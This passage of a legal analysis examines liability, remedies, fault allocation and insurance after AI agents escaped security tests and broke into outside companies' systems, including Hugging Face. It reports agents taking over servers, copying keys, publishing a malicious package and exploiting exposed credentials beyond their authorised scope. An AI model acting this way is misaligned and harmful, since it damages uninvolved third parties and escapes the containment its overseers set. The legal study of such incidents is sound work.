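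The file-storage company would therefore want to show that the agents damaged its property. It could argue that a server running altered software under someone else's control is damaged until somebody rebuilds it. The developer would reply that the hardware works as well as it ever did. If the court agrees with the company, the company can claim most or all of the $2.2 million, because that loss follows from the damage. Otherwise, it gets nothing in negligence.

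The company has the better argument on principle, because the rule is meant to stop claims from people whom an accident affects only indirectly, and this company is affected directly. But it could still lose. In 2014 a federal judge applying California law dismissed negligence claims over a hack of Sony's gaming network because the customers' losses were purely economic, although other judges have let similar claims continue.

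Australian courts are more generous. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm. Neighbouring growers had healthy crops but lost their export market because Western Australia banned potatoes grown near an infected farm. The High Court let the growers claim, partly because they had no way to protect themselves.

### Intel's unwanted emails

Trespass to chattels is the tort of intentionally interfering with someone's movable property, and American lawyers have applied it to computers since the 1990s. It would suit the file-storage company, because the economic loss rule mainly limits negligence claims. However, because the tort requires intent, a claimant again needs someone at the developer whose intention counts.

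California also requires actual harm to the computer. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel spent staff time trying to block the emails, and employees spent time reading them. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's supreme court held that this was not trespass, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor made them work less well. The cost of trying to block the emails did not count as harm to the computers.

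The file-storage company could meet this requirement because it lost control of its servers. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably meet it too, since agents took full control of at least one machine. The company that Anthropic's internal research model broke into has a much weaker case. If its only loss was the cost of checking its application, *Hamidi* suggests that it has no claim in trespass.

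### What counts as loss under the hacking statutes

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems and data. Lost revenue counts only if an interruption of service caused it. A civil claim normally requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Work by the victim's own staff counts as a loss. Facebook sued Power Ventures, a website that kept collecting data from Facebook after being told to stop. In 2016 an appeals court held that the hours Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding were a loss under the Act, and the trial court later awarded Facebook about $80,000.

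California's section 502 has no $5,000 minimum. It lets the owner of a computer or data claim compensation, including what the owner reasonably spent to check whether the intruder had altered, damaged or deleted anything, even if the intruder had done none of these. The company that paid only to check its application could therefore recover its costs if it could prove that someone acted knowingly.

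This is how the hypothetical bill fares under each theory, assuming that the company can prove whatever state of mind or carelessness the theory requires:

| Loss | Negligence | Trespass to chattels | Federal Act | Section 502 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation, $1.2 million | Only if the servers count as damaged property | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials, $0.3 million | Same | Probably | Yes | Probably |
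| Downtime, $0.5 million | Same | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Notices, $0.2 million | Same | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Reputation, $5 million | Doubtful | Doubtful | Very doubtful | Doubtful |

The company is most likely to recover the first $2.2 million under the federal Act if it can prove intent, and section 502 is nearly as good if it can prove knowledge. On the evidence published about the 2026 incidents, it is doubtful that the company could prove either. Carelessness is easier to prove, but the economic loss rule could prevent the company from recovering anything on that basis. A legislature could fix this by letting victims of carelessness claim the response costs that the hacking statutes already list.

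### The $5 million reputation

Damage to reputation is the largest loss and the least likely to be recovered. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers lost revenue only when an interruption of service caused it, which excludes revenue lost when customers leave months later because they no longer trust the company. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" as focused on technological harms, such as corrupted files.

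The other theories don't rule the item out as clearly, but the company would have to prove the amount with reasonable certainty. In *Sargon v. USC* (2012), a small dental implant company claimed hundreds of millions of dollars in lost profits, arguing that it would have become a market leader. The California Supreme Court upheld a decision to exclude its expert's testimony as speculative.

A hacked company also has to separate the harm done by the attack from the harm done by its own poor security. Customers might leave because they learned that an application had no login, a flaw that existed before the agents found it. The company would do better to claim for the loss of a few named customers who said they cancelled because of the break-in.

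Hugging Face would find such a claim particularly hard to make. It caught the intruders itself, which may have impressed some customers. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia, the chipmaker, was buying the company for $12.93 billion, nearly three times the $4.5 billion at which investors had valued it in 2023. The price might have been higher without the attack, but an expert would struggle to estimate by how much.

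### Customers and their data

The file-storage company's customers also have losses, since they replace keys, check their accounts and worry about what the agents copied. Their negligence claims are weaker than the company's because most of these losses are purely economic and the customers are further removed from the accident. A customer whose files the agents copied may have a stronger claim under section 502, which protects owners of data as well as owners of computers.

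Exposed data is hard to price because the owner still has it. In *Andrews v. Sirius XM* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the lost value of a man's personal information was not a loss under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is more helpful to individuals. It allows compensation for distress, and the EU's top court ruled in 2023 that fear of misuse can be enough. But the claimant has to show that the defendant broke the regulation, and it is unsettled how that would apply to a developer whose agents copied the data without being asked.

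Customers might sue the hacked file-storage company instead. A California privacy statute lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving any loss, if an intruder takes certain kinds of sensitive data because of a business's poor security. If 10,000 customers qualified, the company would owe at least $1 million, on top of the $7.2 million.

### Why a victim might not sue

The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, ruled out legal action for now while calling for a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks.

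The cost of suing may explain some of his reluctance. Suppose the file-storage company's lawyers think it has a 30% chance of recovering the $2.2 million. The claim is then worth $660,000 on average, and a lawsuit that depends on getting internal documents from a large AI developer could easily cost more than that. Section 502 allows a court to award lawyers' fees to a plaintiff who wins, but the company would have to pay its lawyers until then and bear the cost itself if it lost.

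A lawsuit would also let the developer demand the victim's records of every flaw the agents used and every warning the victim's staff ignored. A company whose business depends on its customers' trust may prefer to pay for its own clean-up rather than disclose those records.

Business relationships also affect whether a company sues. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and Business Today reports that the two companies worked together to resolve the breach. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and has invested in it. Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, it can decide whether Hugging Face sues, and it would have little reason to damage its relationship with such a large customer to recover clean-up costs.

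Hugging Face could still change its mind and sue. A victim has two years to sue under the federal Act and three under section 502, counted from the conduct or from when the victim discovered the damage. Hugging Face should therefore have until July 2028 to sue under the federal Act.

### LASST's diverted staff time

The lawsuits so far come from people the agents did not hack. LASST, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, cannot claim compensation under section 502 because it does not own or lease the affected computers or data. It is suing under the Unfair Competition Law instead, which requires standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles it to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

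LASST relies on the staff time it spent explaining the attack, which it says it was "required" to divert from its normal activities, according to The Pulse of NH. This argument has some legal support. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The court held that staff time can be enough to sue if an organisation spends it protecting an existing mission, not preparing the lawsuit.

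OpenAI's best reply is that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did not divert any resources, because explaining the dangers of new technology to regulators seems to be part of its purpose. But advising doctors about insurers was also normal work for the medical association. The result may depend on LASST's timesheets, especially on whether it can separate the hours spent on public education from those spent on the complaint. Being in state court helps LASST, because the US Supreme Court was much less sympathetic to this kind of standing in a 2024 case about abortion pills.

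LASST also makes a broader argument that does not depend on the hacking statute. It says it is unfair for OpenAI to keep "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (quoted by Lotz). Lotz connects this with an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence. LASST is essentially objecting that OpenAI creates a danger and then tells others to protect themselves from it.

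Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will receive no money. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law can get an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and restitution (the return of money or property that the defendant took), but not damages. Lotz reports that LASST wants an injunction against "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. If a court used only those words, OpenAI could again say after the next escape that nobody knew about it. The broader parts of the request, against unfair practices that threaten serious harm, would do more to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

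The four nonprofits that sued five developers on 12 November face the same standing question and the same limit on remedies. Tom's Guide, in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* (2026), names them as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. That would protect future victims more than anything LASST has proposed, but a judge is far less likely to order it.

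### What California is asking for

California's Attorney General doesn't need to show that he lost anything, because state law authorises him to sue on the public's behalf. NPR, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state wants OpenAI to pay "monetary damages". The complaint's title lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, but not damages. The difference matters to Hugging Face because damages are the remedy meant to compensate victims for their losses.

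The injunction could make future tests safer. It would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

**Civil penalties** punish the defendant, and the money goes to public funds. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. If the court counted only 80 losses of control, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and courts can count misleading statements separately, so the penalties for OpenAI's safety assurances could be far larger than those for the break-ins. In 2022 a California appeals court approved a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson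 for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 242,000 violations at $1,250 each.

IBTimes UK reports that the state wants **restitution** of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and **disgorgement** of its profits from the alleged misconduct. Restitution would not cover Hugging Face's forensic bill, because that money went to the forensic specialists and not to OpenAI. A court might at most order OpenAI to return or delete the code its agents copied. A 2023 California statute sends disgorged profits to a state fund for victims of consumer fraud, and a hacked technology company probably would not qualify.

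**Abatement** means removing a public nuisance, which in California is something that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. OpenAI could reply that most Californians noticed no disruption. The state will presumably rely on the number of incidents and the risk of worse ones.

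Abatement can be expensive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint decades earlier and approved a fund to make older homes safe. The court said the fund was different from damages because the money would remove a continuing hazard, not compensate anyone for past harm.

A similar fund for AI tests might pay organisations to close the flaws that escaped agents exploited, or to replace keys that are still exposed. This would fit the California Attorney General's argument in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But the fund would not pay for the work Hugging Face did in July. The Attorney General has not publicly described such a fund, and a judge may decide that an order to run safer tests would remove the hazard at lower cost.

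Hugging Face could bring its own public nuisance claim. California lets private persons sue over a public nuisance if it is "specially injurious" to them, and having agents take over its servers is a different injury from the general public's worry that this might happen. Unlike the state, Hugging Face could ask for damages.

The state's case could help victims indirectly. If a court finds after a trial that OpenAI ran its tests unlawfully, later plaintiffs may be able to stop OpenAI from disputing the same facts. The trial could also make public documents that a small victim could not afford to obtain. If the case settles without an admission, as many such cases do, it will help victims much less.

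### Florida's older suit

Florida's Attorney General is seeking damages from OpenAI, but he sued on 1 June, five weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous advice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The claims include negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, damages and disgorgement (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

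Florida's consumer protection statute lets the state claim damages on behalf of consumers, which it defines to include businesses. In principle, a Florida company hacked by OpenAI's agents could benefit from such a claim. But Florida's June complaint is about people who used ChatGPT, so the state would probably have to amend it first.

Florida brought the break-ins into the case in September, when it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. The National Law Review calls this a second suit, but *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes it as a request in the existing case, still undecided in mid-November. OpenAI could object that an order about how it tests unreleased models has little to do with a complaint about how it sells a chatbot.

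Taken together, the remedies in these suits would do the following:

| Remedy | What it does | Who benefits | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Pay for past losses | The victims | Florida, over ChatGPT |
| Restitution | Returns what the defendant took | Whoever it was taken from | California |
| Disgorgement | Takes away the defendant's profits | Mostly public funds | California, Florida |
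| Civil penalties | Punish the defendant | Public funds | California, Florida |
| Abatement | Removes a continuing hazard | People still at risk | California |
| Injunction | Changes the defendant's conduct | Possible future victims | California, Florida, LASST, the four nonprofits |

### The Australian government as a victim

Australia would have to sue for itself to get compensation for the data that OpenAI's models allegedly took from its government websites in June, because neither California nor Florida can claim it.

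Australia could sue in the United States. The federal Act covers many foreign computers and includes governmental entities in its definition of a person, and section 502 protects any owner of a computer or of data. Australia would have to prove intent or knowledge, like any other plaintiff. It should be able to recover the cost of repairing its own website, but it might not recover the cost of a police investigation, because American courts often refuse to let a government charge a wrongdoer for ordinary public services.

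In Australia, the government could sue in negligence and rely on the more generous approach in *Perre*. It may have less to gain from suing than a company would, because it has lost no customers and can respond through regulation or diplomacy.

If any patients' health records were exposed, those patients could sue for serious invasion of privacy, which Australians have been able to do since June 2025. They wouldn't have to prove that they lost money, but the statute limits damages for distress to about A$480,000. The invasion has to be intentional or reckless, so a patient's case would be much stronger if OpenAI's staff knew before June that agents were getting into outside systems and kept running the tests than if they found out afterwards.

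## How the bill is divided among developer, test contractor, suppliers and victim

Once a victim proves a compensable loss, the court must divide it among everyone whose carelessness contributed. Suppose a test contractor runs a hacking test for a developer, the AI agent escapes the test network, and a company with no part in the test has $10 million in recoverable losses. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer for switching off the model's safeguards and not monitoring the test, 25% to the contractor for leaving the test network connected to the internet, and 15% to the victim for a weak database password. The contractor can pay only $1 million.

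### Who covers the contractor's shortfall

**Comparative fault** reduces a victim's damages by the victim's own share of the fault. This victim loses 15%, so it can recover at most $8.5 million. The contractor's share is $2.5 million, and $1.5 million of that will go unpaid.

**Joint and several liability** lets the victim collect the full $8.5 million from any liable defendant. Here the victim would collect $1 million from the contractor and $7.5 million from the developer. The developer would then have a $1.5 million claim for **contribution**, which is a claim against another wrongdoer for its unpaid share, but the contractor has no money left. Under **several liability**, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer pays $6 million, the contractor pays $1 million, and the victim receives $7 million.

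As a compromise, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, splits the shortfall among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The developer's share of the fault is four times the victim's, so the developer would cover $1.2 million of the missing $1.5 million and the victim would lose the other $0.3 million.

| Rule | Developer pays | Contractor pays | Victim receives |
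|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $7.5 million | $1 million | $8.5 million |
| Shared shortfall | $7.2 million | $1 million | $8.2 million |
| Several liability | $6 million | $1 million | $7 million |

California applies joint and several liability to economic damages, which are verifiable financial losses such as repair costs and lost business. Under Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, each defendant owes only a share of non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering, based on its own fault. Nearly all of a hacked company's losses are economic, so in California this victim would receive $8.5 million if it had a valid claim. The rule against recovering pure economic loss in negligence could defeat that claim.

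The victim's location could greatly affect how much it recovers. English law also lets a victim collect everything from one wrongdoer, who can then claim contribution from the others. In Australian states, each wrongdoer is generally liable only for its own share when carelessness causes economic loss or property damage, so an Australian victim would receive $7 million. In Virginia, which has many data centres, a victim whose own carelessness contributed to the accident still recovers nothing in negligence, so a company there could lose its entire claim because of the weak password.

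Comparative fault is mainly a defence to negligence. Courts generally don't let an intentional wrongdoer pay less because the victim was careless, so a plaintiff who could prove that the developer knew about the break-in might recover the full $10 million.

The contractor may also be able to limit its liability by settling with the victim. In California, a defendant that does so in good faith is protected from contribution claims by the other defendants. A judge deciding whether the settlement is in good faith considers the defendant's finances and insurance limits as well as its likely share of fault. This contractor might settle for its $1 million, and the developer could not pursue it for the rest even if the contractor's business later recovered.

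### Four developers and one test environment

Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's cases, was also testing models for Anthropic's competitors. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). OpenAI (2026) described a similar break-in at a real website. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*).

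Irregular says the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). In early August, the company had declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

Meta's and Google's statements would support different divisions of fault. Meta blamed Irregular's configuration. Google said it had worked with its testing partner to adjust the procedures, the affected companies suffered no damage, and it did not consider the behaviour misalignment. If there was no damage, there would be no negligence liability to divide.

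Anthropic said that precautions by either itself or Irregular could have prevented the incidents. Either firm could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, or watched the logs during the tests. Anthropic added that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A victim's lawyer would quote that statement, but Anthropic presented it as a way of learning from mistakes, not as an admission of legal fault.

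Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that "human oversight" led the company to give a fictional target a name that matched a real domain, and that the environment had unintended internet access. It also spreads the blame by arguing that the models attacked the real domain without being instructed to, and that the domain lacked several common security practices.

Irregular would have trouble avoiding a substantial share of the bill, because it built the environment and chose the name, and the same flaw affected four customers. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which helps explain why nobody noticed. But it also says it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, and a contractor working at that scale should expect rare events.

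Irregular's best argument is that the developers also had chances to prevent the break-ins. According to Anthropic, none of the prompts in its four cases specified which systems were in scope. Irregular says these tests usually have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. If the developers insisted on those deadlines, a jury might blame them for some of the haste.

The split should probably differ from case to case. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but each of the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July involved a different one. Irregular's choice of name for a fictional target led Claude Opus 4.7 to a real company with the same name, which it attacked. The name clash played no part when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. When Anthropic later re-ran parts of that test, clearer signs of a real environment made no meaningful difference to the model's behaviour, and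 it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A jury could reasonably put more of the fault for the package on Anthropic, which trained the model.

Either firm might try to escape liability by pointing to a **superseding cause**, a later event so independent and unexpected that the law stops blaming whoever was careless earlier. Irregular could argue that the model's recklessness superseded the firm's own mistake. That argument should fail, because an event is not superseding if it is the danger that made the earlier conduct careless, and hacking tests are isolated because the model may hack whatever it can reach. Anthropic would have a similar problem if it blamed the open connection, since a developer that removes a model's safeguards relies on someone to contain it properly.

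Constantin contrasts an explanation based on the models' capability with one based on how a supplier was managed. A court can accept both and assign each cause a percentage of the fault. It could not assign a percentage to the model itself, however. AB 316 lets a defendant present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", and a model is presumably neither. Any blame for the model's behavior would have to fall on the company that trained it or the one that ran it.

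Developers could also owe the contractor's share. A business is normally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but in California it can be liable to bystanders if the work carries a "peculiar risk", such as demolition beside a busy pavement. If hacking tests qualified, the developer in the $10 million example would be responsible for 85% of the fault even in a state with several liability. The traditional rule covers physical harm, though, so it may not help a company whose data an agent copied.

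Victims will usually prefer to sue the developer because it can pay more than the test contractor. Irregular, a test contractor, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery. It could probably pay $2.5 million, but a 25% share of a $1 billion loss would be $250 million, more than half of that valuation. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to its prospectus, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

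### How much a weak password should cost the victim

In this example, every ten percentage points of fault that a jury assigns to the victim costs the victim $1 million, so defendants have good reason to investigate its security. They would find evidence of weaknesses. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and systems that required no login. Xinhua, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in two of the Google runs Gemini used login credentials it had found in public repositories.

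The defendant has to prove that the victim failed to take reasonable care, and what is reasonable depends on who the victim is. A small business with an obscure website can't be expected to have a security team. The security company whose scanner installed Mythos 5's package is in a weaker position, because its business was handling malicious software and the code was able to take its credentials.

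Juries may be unsympathetic to this defence. Irregular says that most frontier models exploited the domain easily. A firm that knows this has more reason to keep the models it tests away from the many real websites with the same weaknesses.

### The software supplier and the borrowed computer

OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in JFrog's Artifactory. JFrog would share the fault only if it had been careless. An unknown flaw does not prove carelessness, since even competent programmers leave flaws in large programs. A plaintiff would need other evidence, such as proof that JFrog skipped ordinary security checks or ignored a report of the problem.

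JFrog could also argue that it sells Artifactory for storing packages, and that OpenAI chose to use it to contain hacking agents. This argument is stronger for July than for May, because by July agents had already got through Artifactory twice. OpenAI could not get contribution from JFrog unless JFrog was itself liable to Hugging Face, and on the public evidence it probably wasn't.

Artifactory is on the market, unlike OpenAI's research model, so a product liability claim is possible. But such claims mostly exclude purely financial losses, so Hugging Face's claim would again depend largely on whether a hijacked server counts as damaged property.

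The liability of the Modal customer whose unsecured application the agents used as a base is harder to judge. California's supreme court considered a similar question in two cases about stolen vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her key in the ignition, and a thief stole the car and hit a motorcyclist. She was not liable, because an owner normally has no duty to protect strangers from a thief's bad driving. In *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), workers left a two-ton truck overnight in a rough part of town with the key inside. The court upheld a verdict against them, because theft was likely there and a heavy truck driven by a thief is especially dangerous.

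An ordinary website with a weak password looks like the car in *Richards*. An application that lets anyone on the internet run commands on a powerful machine looks more like the truck, since automated programs constantly search for such openings. But no court seems to have settled how far this reasoning extends to hijacked computers, and a judge might worry about making millions of careless computer owners liable for what intruders do.

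Joint and several liability makes that worry more serious. Suppose the jury moved 5% of the fault in the example from the developer to the owner of such a computer. The owner's share would be $500,000, but the victim could legally demand the whole $8.5 million from the owner. The victim is unlikely to do so when the developer is wealthy, but if the developer were bankrupt, a hobbyist with a badly configured server could face most of the bill.

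### What a testing contract can change

The developer and the contractor can agree in advance to divide the bill differently between themselves. An **indemnity** is a promise to cover another party's losses or liabilities. A **liability cap** limits what one party can owe the other. An **insurance clause** requires a party to carry a certain amount of cover. The four developers and Irregular have not published their contracts, so the figures below continue the invented example. They apply if the victim collects its $8.5 million from the developer, which then seeks reimbursement from the contractor.

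| Term in the testing contract | Contractor repays | Developer ends up paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | $1 million of the $2.5 million it owes | $7.5 million |
| Contractor indemnifies developer in full | $1 million of the $8.5 million it owes | $7.5 million |
| Cap of $500,000 on all claims against contractor | $0.5 million | $8 million |
| Developer indemnifies contractor | Nothing | $8.5 million |
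| Contractor must carry $5 million of liability cover, and the policy pays | $2.5 million | $6 million |

The full indemnity is worth nothing extra to the developer because the contractor had only $1 million, while the insurance clause is worth $1.5 million. The National Law Review advises companies to check both their indemnities and their "additional insured" provisions, which add one company to another's policy. It also warns that responsibility can be split among a developer, a test contractor and a customer when each controls part of an AI system.

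The victim receives $8.5 million in every row because the contract doesn't bind the victim. Even a clause making the contractor solely responsible would not stop the victim from suing the developer. A contract can still help the victim indirectly where liability is several. If the developer has promised to pay whatever the contractor owes, the victim should receive $8.5 million instead of $7 million, because the developer's money is available to cover the contractor's share.

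Contracts also affect how a court assigns fault. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test and how to report incidents. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If a contractor breaks such a term and an agent escapes, the developer will have good evidence that the contractor should bear a larger share of the fault. The contractor will have some evidence for shifting fault back to the developer if the developer never checked compliance.

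*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus discloses "uncapped indemnities". These indemnities seem more likely to protect customers than test contractors. Anthropic's commercial terms already promise to defend business customers against claims that their use of Claude infringes intellectual property, and such promises are common in technology contracts. It is unclear whether any of the indemnities cover testing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the prospectus does disclose that models could gain access to third-party systems and that Anthropic could be sued over harm they cause.

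### When a government runs the test

In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, the institute gave the agents internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also disabled the models' cyber classifiers. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events the institute identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside internet services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

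The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets a victim sue the British government for torts committed by its servants or agents, largely as if it were a private employer. The claim succeeds only if that person would have been personally liable, so the victim would need to identify a careless official and could not rely on the model's behaviour alone.

There is some evidence of carelessness. The institute itself said a possible cause was that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. The test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The government could answer that its monitoring caught the problem and that staff contained it within about an hour of detection. OpenAI had at least as much warning as the institute, so a victim might claim against both. The Act applies the ordinary rules on contribution and victims'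 fault to the government.

An American victim would probably have to bring that claim in England. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's suit alleging that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. US law allows suits against foreign states for some torts, but the court held that the whole tort must take place in the United States, and the spyware had come from abroad.

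The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If one of its tests harmed an American company, the company would have to claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for the negligence of federal employees. It could not rely on strict liability, which the Supreme Court ruled out in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military jet's sonic boom. The Act also excludes the negligence of independent contractors and claims that arise in a foreign country.

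The biggest obstacle to a claim against the government is the discretionary-function exception, which protects policy choices, even bad ones. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a court asks whether the employee had a choice, and then whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. A decision to allow internet access because realistic tests are more informative might well be protected. If an employee ignored a written rule to disconnect the network, the exception would not apply, because the rule left the employee no choice.

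If the exception does apply, another party bears the government's share. If an immune government body took the contractor's place in the $10 million example, the developer would pay $8.5 million under joint and several liability and have no claim for contribution. Under several liability, the victim would receive only $6 million.

### Protection for independent evaluators

Independent researchers who test AI models face a different legal risk. The developer may sue them or close their accounts for breaking its terms of use. In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by developers not to take legal action against good-faith safety research. Some developers already make similar promises to people who report security flaws.

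These promises do not cover harm to third parties. OpenAI can waive its own right to sue a researcher, but not Hugging Face's. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research does not prevent such lawsuits either. It applies only to criminal charges, and only to research designed to avoid harming anyone.

An evaluator that runs hacking agents could therefore be liable for all of a victim's economic losses in California, even if the developer was mostly at fault. That gives a small nonprofit a serious reason not to run the test. A legislature could give evaluators immunity, but in places with several liability the victim would then lose the evaluator's share. It would be fairer for the developer to indemnify the evaluator, at least for ordinary carelessness, since the developer gets to use the results and can better afford the loss.

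## Which existing insurance policies would pay

The file-storage company that agents broke into has a $7.2 million bill. Its own insurer may pay part of that within weeks, without a lawsuit, because the insurer doesn't need proof of negligence. If the company does sue the developer, the claim could fall under one or more of the developer's liability policies, each of which covers a different kind of liability.

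### The victim's own cyber policy

A sample cyber policy from the insurer Chubb (2019) shows how own-loss cover works. It pays response costs after any "actual or reasonably suspected Network Security Failure". The company can therefore claim as soon as it has good reason to suspect an intruder, even if it doesn't know that the intruder was an AI agent or who was running it. The form would cover the company's losses roughly as follows:

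| Loss | Does the form cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, $1.2 million | Yes, if outside specialists did the work | It covers forensic firms but not security upgrades |
| Credentials, $0.3 million | No, if employees did the work | It excludes wages |
| Downtime, $0.5 million | Yes, if the break-in was "malicious or fraudulent" | It covers lost profit and continuing expenses |
| Notices, $0.2 million | Yes, if a privacy law requires them | It covers the cost of complying with such laws |
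| Reputation, $5 million | No | It covers a public relations firm, but not business lost later |

The company would collect at most $1.9 million minus its deductible, the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays itself.

This policy form pays less to a company that uses its own staff for clean-up than to one that hires outsiders, although the federal hacking statute counts staff time as a loss. Under a policy with similar terms, Hugging Face could claim for its outside forensic specialists but not for its own engineers' time.

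An insurer might refuse to pay for the downtime, arguing that software has no malice and the agents were only trying to do well on a test. The company would reply that the agents altered its software and copied its keys, which is malicious whatever the purpose. The company should probably win, because courts usually read unclear policy wording in the policyholder's favour.

A commentary on Mondaq argues that existing cyber policies do not make clear whether an autonomous agent's activity triggers cover. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the developer than for the victim, whose policy was bought to cover intrusions by outsiders. AI exclusions are also less of a threat in cyber insurance. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, it is one of the few kinds of insurance in which insurers seem to be strengthening their cover against AI-driven attacks.

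### The insurer's right to sue the developer

After paying, the insurer can use the company's legal rights to recover its money from whoever caused the loss, which is called **subrogation**. The insurer must prove everything the company would have had to prove, and the developer can use the same defences against the insurer as against the company, including the economic loss rule and any carelessness by the company.

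Suppose the developer settles all claims for $1 million after the insurer has paid the company $1.8 million. The company might recover $2.2 million in court, so it is still missing $400,000 for the credentials and the deductible. In California, a policyholder must generally recover its whole loss before the insurer receives anything, unless the policy says otherwise. The company would therefore take $400,000 and the insurer $600,000. But if the $5 million reputation estimate counted as part of the loss, the company would keep the entire $1 million.

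Although Hugging Face has decided not to sue for now, its insurer could still sue OpenAI if Hugging Face has a policy like Chubb's and the insurer has paid a claim. The insurer would have less reason than Hugging Face or Nvidia to protect a business relationship with OpenAI.

The insurer's right to recover its payment from OpenAI has limits. If Hugging Face had waived claims against OpenAI in its customer contract before the attack, the waiver would usually bind the insurer too. If Hugging Face gave up its claim after the attack without the insurer's consent, the insurer could probably refuse to pay, since policies normally forbid policyholders to damage that right. An insurer that also covers OpenAI's liability would have little reason to sue, because it might have to pay part of the judgment.

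Subrogation could be especially useful when an agent causes many small losses. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems. Each owner might decide that suing wasn't worth it, but an insurer that covered several of them could spread the cost of lawyers and experts across their claims.

### The developer's four policies

Now suppose the company and its insurer sue the developer for the $2.2 million. The developer has four policies that might seem relevant:

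| Policy | What triggers it | Most likely obstacle to this claim |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Accidental bodily injury or property damage, and some other wrongs such as libel | Electronic data is not tangible property |
| Cyber liability | A claim over a failure of security or privacy | The wording may require a failure on the developer's own network |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | A claim over faulty technology services or products | The developer was testing for itself, not serving a customer |
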